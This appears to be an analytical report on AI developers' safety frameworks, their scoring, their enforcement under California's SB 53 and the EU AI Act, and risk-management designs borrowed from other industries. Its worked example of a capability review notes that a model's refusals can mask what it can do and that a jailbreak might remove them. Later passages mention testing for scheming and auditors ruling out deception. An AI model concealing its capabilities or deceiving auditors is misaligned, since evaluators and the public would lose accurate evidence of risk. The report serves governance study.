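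Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that their standard is aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They therefore also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had for each criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from their rivals.

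All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on looking for unknown risks. Most frameworks list a few dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but give no process for finding others. Crowding out could explain this pattern if the listed dangers took up everyone's attention. But a developer may look for new dangers without saying so in its framework. Anthropic described open-ended testing for them in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit because they scored only frameworks.

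No company scored as high as 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A clear tolerance might state a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, with a probability. Most developers use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Each company then sets its real tolerance through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily see when that tolerance loosens. Several companies also measure their risks against their competitors', so they could all become more lax without any of them appearing to.

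The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses AI companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer edition, the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The institute found that developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

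| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Risk assessment grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | D− | F |

The two sets of framework results broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. The institute grades frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use, so a flaw in those headings would affect both.

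### Do scorecards reward writing over practice?

Stelling and colleagues admit that their method could reward box-ticking. They check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A developer could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything, or for an audit by people who know little about AI. A developer with careful staff but a short document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

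Developers' scores for their written frameworks did not always match their wider safety work or conduct. Meta's framework scored a point higher than Google DeepMind's because it described threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail and used fewer discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that counts a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. xAI had the second-highest score for modelling how risks could lead to harm, but it released Grok 4 without a model card after its framework had promised to share evaluation results.

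G42, a technology company, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. The help may have made G42 safer, but its score can't show whether it did, because people who know the marking scheme can write a document that scores well.

The institute's grades allow a rough check, because its risk assessment grade covers tests that companies have carried out and excludes promises. If companies were mostly good at writing, their framework grades should be higher than their risk assessment grades. They were higher at five of the nine companies, the same at three and lower at Google DeepMind. The gaps were small, and two of the five, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, had published no framework. Their framework grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. The index also has biases, since it gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for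 endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

Scorecards reward developers for firm, detailed promises, while SB 53 gives cautious lawyers a reason to avoid such promises. Anthropic's two documents fit both incentives, whether or not the company intended this. Its voluntary policy earned the top score, and its compliance framework limits what the state can enforce.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

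No developer appears to have been publicly penalized under SB 53 for breaking its framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that only the attorney general can recover a penalty, by bringing a civil action, and that the amount depends on how serious the violation is. The maximum of $1 million per violation is small for these companies. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year, so the maximum would have equaled about 26 minutes of revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

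California has used broader laws against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack. He subpoenaed the company at the end of September, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A federal probe of OpenAI and other developers also seemed likely to escalate, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

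Bonta sued on 16 November. The first page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. He wants civil penalties and an order for OpenAI to stop its risky testing. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

The suit resembles the British regulator's case against Citigroup, in which a broad principle covered trades that no specific rule had forbidden. A broad law can apply to an incident that did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. It may also frighten other developers into defensive compliance, because they cannot predict what a court will consider a nuisance.

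In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the Governor of California released recommendations that go beyond tighter reporting and would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. They would also let the state order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. A state standard would prevent a company from satisfying the law with a thin document of its own, but it could go out of date faster than the companies' frameworks.

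The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post and urged the office to be more active.

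On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, treats them as a sign that active enforcement has begun. Asking for documents is a sensible first step, but producing documents is what a box-ticking company does best. The office could learn more by testing models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, so it will have to choose which claims to check.

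### When developers did more than a test required

Some decisions suggest judgment rather than box-ticking. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards although its tests could not show whether the model had crossed the threshold. A company that only ticked boxes could have treated the lack of proof as a pass. In February 2026, by contrast, OpenAI was uncertain about long-range autonomy and decided that the disputed safeguards were not required. The two companies had different rules and models, but the contrast suggests that staff can be cautious within a framework if they want to be.

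OpenAI also deserves some credit for classing GPT-5.3-Codex as "High". That decision exposed OpenAI to the argument over safeguards, and a company determined to avoid trouble could have concluded that the model fell just short of the threshold.

The Future of Life Institute reports that some models in early 2026 crossed thresholds that companies themselves judged too serious for release without strong restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It also credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming and OpenAI with varied outside testing. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally. If approaching legal deadlines prompted any of this work, compliance led developers to pay more attention to hazards.

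These examples are biased towards caution, because companies publicise it. Critics have the opposite bias. The Midas Project, for example, looks for commitments that developers weakened or broke. Neither side keeps a full list of releases, including those that staff delayed or changed over a concern, so nobody can say how common either kind of decision is.

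## Organisational designs that keep risk judgment alive

Several organisational designs aim to make caution like Anthropic's over ASL-3 depend less on who is deciding. Banks, engineers and shops have tried most of them, but few have measured whether the designs reduced danger.

### Sorting risks into rules and debate

When Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive in 2007, he promised to make safety his top priority. His new rules required employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and banned texting while driving. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, use BP as an example of a company that treated risk as a compliance issue. They sort risks into three kinds, each managed differently.

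| Kind of risk | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable | An employee bribes an official | Rules, limits and internal audit |
| Strategy | An oil company drills in very deep water | Open debate, with people assigned to challenge the plan |
| External | An earthquake or a collapse in house prices | Scenarios, stress tests and war games |

A company can forbid bribery because it gains nothing lasting from it. But it takes strategy risks on purpose, so someone has to keep asking whether they are still worth taking. Kaplan and Mikes think rules can do harm when applied to strategy risks, by encouraging a "checklist mentality" that discourages challenge. Keeping the categories of risk separate should also limit false assurance, because a good record of putting lids on coffee cups would no longer count as evidence about the safety of an oil well.

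At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, employees attend workshops where they anonymously rate each risk's impact, its likelihood and the strength of existing controls, then argue about the ratings. The company funds projects that reduce risk efficiently, which gives managers a reason to reveal dangers they might otherwise play down. It also gives them a reason to exaggerate, so Hydro One has technical experts challenge their figures.

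The evidence consists of case studies, and later findings undermined one of them. Kaplan and Mikes praised JPMorgan Chase for the strong risk management that helped it through the 2008 crisis. A year after that praise, a Senate inquiry into the bank's huge "whale" trading losses found that staff had routinely disregarded breaches of risk limits, according to Power, Ashby and Palermo in *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*.

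The categories are also hard to keep apart. Deep-water drilling is a strategy risk, but the Deepwater Horizon crew would have benefited from a firm rule about what counted as a passed pressure test. Kaplan and Leonard (2020), in *Novel Risks*, point out that unfamiliar dangers can arise during apparently routine work, while existing policies lead managers to believe they have dealt with the risk. Once managers have classified a danger as "preventable", they may stop discussing it. Debate can also become a ritual, as it did in 2007 and 2008, when many banks ran stress tests whose worst case was that American house prices would stop rising.

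### Engineers who do not answer to the project

A project manager who reports a serious fault may miss her launch date, which gives her a reason to call the fault minor. An engineer outside the project can grade it without that incentive, so independence is mainly a remedy for distorted assessment.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Investigators recommended that the programme that had to meet the launch schedule should no longer decide technical requirements or exceptions to them, and NASA gave those decisions to a separate technical authority. The remaining shuttles flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that the change worked. Two crews had been lost in the first 113 shuttle flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%.

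Kaplan and Mikes describe a similar arrangement at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds robotic spacecraft. A board of independent experts meets once or twice a year to challenge each project's design and its estimates of risk. One member said, "We tear each other apart". The board also decides how much money and time each project must hold in reserve. A simple extension of an earlier mission needs a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a component that has never worked even on Earth needs 50% to 75%.

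The reserve makes bad news easier to report. Suppose a new component has a budget of $20 million and a 60% reserve of $12 million. An engineer who finds a fault that will cost $5 million to fix can report it without threatening the launch. Without the reserve, the same report might delay the mission, and her colleagues would have reason to doubt her. JPL keeps its standard by setting money aside in advance, whereas Anthropic dealt with a similar problem by dropping its commitment to pause.

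A board that meets twice a year suits JPL because the dangers of spaceflight come from known physics and change slowly, but AI developers release new models every few months. Independent review also achieves little if the reviewer does no work, as QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case showed.

### Looking for failure before it happens

Some researchers study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. According to them, staff treat a small fault as a possible sign of a larger one, and in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem decides, regardless of rank. These habits should reduce false assurance, because staff don't take a month without accidents as proof of safety.

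At an airline that Power and colleagues studied for comparison with banks, safety staff responded to a near miss by asking which control had prevented something worse, and what would have happened if that control had failed too. Several had been pilots and some still flew, so they could interpret the data. They had also learned to distrust some figures. When the regulator asked for a particular measure, the number of reports could jump because people had misclassified events.

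Researchers chose to study high-reliability organisations because of their good safety records, so it is hard to know whether these habits caused the records. Other organisations may have had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway. Aircraft carriers also have large crews who train constantly, and a company that copies only their vocabulary shouldn't expect the same results.

In a pre-mortem, team members imagine before a project starts that it has failed badly, and each writes down why. People often keep quiet about their doubts once a plan has support, especially under an overbearing manager. A pre-mortem makes finding objections the task, so a junior engineer can raise one without seeming disloyal. But a team that holds one before every launch may learn which objections are safe to mention, and its manager can file the list as proof that she invited challenge. An organisation can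 check for this by counting how often pre-mortems have changed a plan.

### Removing rules that do no safety work

If record-keeping takes time away from dealing with hazards, an organisation can try keeping fewer records. Dekker asked a room of safety practitioners why companies didn't drop the bureaucracy and let competent people do their jobs. A member of the safety team at Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, suggested trying it. *The Woolworths Project* (Oberg, 2017) reports on the resulting year-long trial in 30 stores, which Dekker supervised.

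| Ten stores in each group | What changed | Injuries that kept staff off work |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | No significant change reported |
| Local ownership | Woolworths removed every safety rule that the law did not require | No significant change reported |
| Ownership and engagement | The same, plus three workshops and help in managing the change | Significant fall |

Nineteen of the 20 stores in the two trial groups stopped using the monthly "safety pack" of checklists, team activities and legal requirements. Managers who no longer had to chase signatures said they spent more time talking to staff about safety. One store identified its badly made box cutters as a hazard and was able to try different knives. Under the old system, Oberg often heard staff say something like "I don't think about safety. I just follow the rules". This is unusually direct testimony that rules can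 displace judgment, although these staff may not have thought much about safety before the rules existed.

The injury result is less certain. Oberg thinks the intervention probably caused the drop in injuries but accepts that she cannot prove it. She argues that researchers' attention can't explain the drop, because they collected data in all three groups but only one group attended the workshops. She does not report assigning stores at random, and judging by the store names, each group appears to have come from a different part of the Brisbane area. Each group had only ten stores, so a few injuries could change the result. Woolworths also paid for her scholarship.

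Oberg reports no significant change in injuries at the stores that only dropped rules. This suggests that the discarded paperwork had done little to prevent injuries, but also that removing rules may not be enough to make people look for hazards. Supermarket injuries are mostly personal-safety incidents, so the trial is weak evidence about removing rules at a refinery.

*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger experiment in a less dangerous setting, a German bakery chain. The researchers asked workers and managers at its 145 stores which checklists took the most time for the least benefit. The firm then removed two of them from a randomly chosen half of the stores. Sales rose by 2.7%, with no measured increase in food waste, theft or complaints from undercover shoppers. Fewer store managers left, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because they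 had relied on the lists for guidance.

Before the trial, regional managers predicted which stores would benefit from the change. Sales rose by 5% in those stores and not at all in the others, so the managers knew something that ordinary data on team size and experience did not reveal. The gain did not seem to come from the time that workers saved, but it coincided with greater trust in the firm and commitment to it. This suggests that the lists did harm in these shops mainly by making capable workers feel distrusted, rather than by taking time from other work.

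The firm later removed one of the two lists from every store and restored the other, which helped staff coordinate production. Asking the people who use a form and then testing its removal is better than cutting a fixed share of the paperwork. A trial of this length can detect lost sales, which appear within weeks, but it would make a rule that prevents one fire every thirty years look useless. Removing paperwork can also become a routine exercise that creates more of it, such as an annual review in which every department must justify its forms by filling in another.

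### Separating risk staff from compliance staff

In many banks, the same people advise on risky decisions and prove to regulators that the bank has followed its rules. When time is short, the advice tends to wait, because usually only the proof has a deadline. Kaplan and Mikes say the banks that failed in 2008 had reduced risk management to a compliance function whose staff had little access to senior managers.

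Power and colleagues spent 18 months studying British banks and insurers, mostly through their risk staff. One bank had an oversight unit that was separate from daily risk management and reported directly to the board. Its purpose was to think more broadly about future dangers, and unlike the ordinary risk managers, it could make a "deep dive" into any part of the business. A member of the unit said that people with an "audit mindset" struggled in such work because it depended on getting colleagues to see what they had missed.

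Some firms told Power and colleagues that regulators' demands for documents were taking attention away from the less tangible parts of risk culture. The firms were describing their own experience, but they would also like less regulation, and nobody measured how their staff spent their time. Power and colleagues also met people they call "gold-platers", for whom risk limits and policies had unintentionally become a system in their own right.

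Staff who keep their distance from the business learn less about it. JP Morgan's private bank put its risk managers beside the people who chose investments. One risk manager told Kaplan and Mikes that when he showed an investment colleague that three proposed trades all added to the same risk, the colleague changed his mind nine times out of ten. A risk manager working at a distance might have found the problem only after the trades. But risk managers who sit with the dealmakers can "go native" and start helping deals through. Power and colleagues do not say which arrangement is better, and they did not test either against losses.

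Programmes meant to improve risk culture can themselves turn into compliance. Members of an insurance institute surveyed by Power and colleagues gave regulators' requirements and expectations as the strongest reasons for starting such programmes. Consultants told one insurer that its risk management was "very well embedded" in the business but the company was not good at "writing it down".

### Giving boards time for risk

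Directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores danger, but they depend on what managers choose to show them. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, branch staff under strong incentives to sell financial products charged customers for ones they had not agreed to buy. The board commissioned an inquiry only after the scandal broke. *Board Compliance* (Armour, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer than 5% of American public companies had a board committee devoted to compliance, separate from the audit committee.

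Companies that had been prosecuted were much more likely to have a board compliance committee, although only five of 374 settlements and plea bargains required one. Armour and colleagues think the settlements created so much new compliance work that boards needed help overseeing it. Working in a heavily regulated industry made little difference, which suggests that boards take compliance seriously mainly after their own company is caught. Companies were also more likely to have a committee if a director had seen one at another firm.

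Written terms of reference suggest that these committees examine compliance policies and staff more closely than accounts committees do. Armour and colleagues don't claim that this reduces misconduct, and their data could not show it. They also note that a board may avoid creating such a committee because investors could take it as a sign of trouble.

A compliance committee could even distract directors from judging risk. They have little time, and hours spent on legal duties cannot go to dangers that no law mentions. The information they read probably matters more than which committee reads it. For example, a table of completed training courses would have reassured the Ministry of Defence about the Nimrod, but a count of open hazards would not have.

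### One inconclusive test, two reviews

Suppose an AI developer's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model completes at least 60 of 100 laboratory tasks related to biological weapons. A new model completes 54, fails 34 and refuses 12.

In a checklist review, a manager confirms that staff ran the required test, the score was below 60, an outside expert saw the results and someone filed the report. The company therefore releases the model with its ordinary safeguards, as its rules allow.

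In the other kind of review, the team has to defend a conclusion, such as "this model would not give a novice meaningful help", to a colleague whose job is to attack it. She asks about the 12 tasks the model refused. A refusal doesn't show that the model couldn't do the task, and a jailbreak might remove the refusal. The model completed 54 of the 88 tasks it attempted, or 61%. If it could do the same share of the other 12, it would complete about seven more, for a total of 61, which is over the limit.

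The team can no longer defend its conclusion. It could repeat the test on a version of the model that does not refuse, or apply the stronger safeguards until it knows more. It also writes down what would change its mind, so a later reader can tell whether the reasoning still holds.

The second review takes longer and can also fail. A team under pressure to release could argue that real users will meet the same refusals, and a tired colleague might accept that. Haddon-Cave worried about this kind of one-sided argument in safety cases, and the remedy depends on the person who challenges it. A checklist that counted refusals separately could also have caught the mistake, but somebody would first have had to notice that refusals mattered. Once somebody has, adding a question about refusals to the checklist is a good way to make sure the next team asks it.

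### What AI developers have adopted

The table shows how far developers had adopted these designs. It draws mainly on Williams and Freund, who described Anthropic's policy as of March 2026, and on evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to 3 June.

| Design | Anthropic | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regular report that argues for a conclusion about overall risk | Yes, every three to six months | None in a structured form, as of March |
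| Audit of the safety framework | A third party checks each year that the company followed its main procedures | The institute urged Google DeepMind and Meta to set one up |
| Protected channel for dissent | Anonymous channel for possible breaches of the policy | Meta has a reasonable written policy but enforces a non-disparagement agreement; the institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a policy |
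| Body that can stop a release | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some risk reports | OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group; it is unclear who could stop a release at Google DeepMind without its executives' agreement |

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a review in which the reviewers must argue for their conclusion. In each report, the company has to assess both overall risk and marginal risk, and explain why it is going ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose five companies release models that could all help with the same attack. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk because the other four are available, even though together they have created the danger. Assessing overall risk makes this combined danger harder to hide. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify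 a decision, its board and the trust must approve the report.

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must also justify each model's remaining risks, but the public sees at most a summary. Publishing the full argument lets outsiders criticise it, as METR did with Anthropic's first Risk Report. The company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, a mistake similar to counting a refusal as a failure, and having to argue for its conclusion had not prevented this. The reports could also become a ritual if staff copy the last one and update the dates.

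Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only procedure, and the EU Code leaves signatories to judge whether their own frameworks are adequate. A useful internal auditor would take one recent release, ask what could have gone wrong that the framework did not cover, and report the answer to the board rather than to the team that made the decision.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing* and propose that independent auditors examine confidential information and judge a whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which is as far as current practice goes, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the fourth, auditors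 could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and several parts of their auditing proposal are meant to prevent this. Auditors would choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's. Their findings would lapse once an important assumption stopped being true, so a developer could not use an old audit to vouch for a changed model. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors. Power's work on auditing gives reason to worry about this oversight, since auditors who expect an inspection may also start to favour work that leaves good records. The proposal has not had a full trial, though METR's reviews of Anthropic show both the value of private figures and how much a company can still keep from the public.

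Channels for dissent matter most when an employee sees a danger that no procedure covers. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for reporting possible violations of its policy, so it may not cover such a danger. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring the largest developers to let staff who work on these risks anonymously report substantial dangers to the public as well as breaches of the law. Anthropic also shows unredacted Risk Reports to employees with ordinary clearance, so many people can look for errors.

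A channel does little good if the people at the top can ignore what comes through it. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. A leader who wants to launch a product is poorly placed to judge whether the group is wrong or too cautious, but it could be, and someone has to make the final decision. Governments sometimes make that decision instead. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security.

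Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a group that has never blocked a release approves everything or has persuaded teams to fix problems early. JPL can point to projects it deferred or cancelled because they could not cover the recommended reserves. An AI developer could keep a similar public record of the releases its board or safety group delayed or changed, and why.
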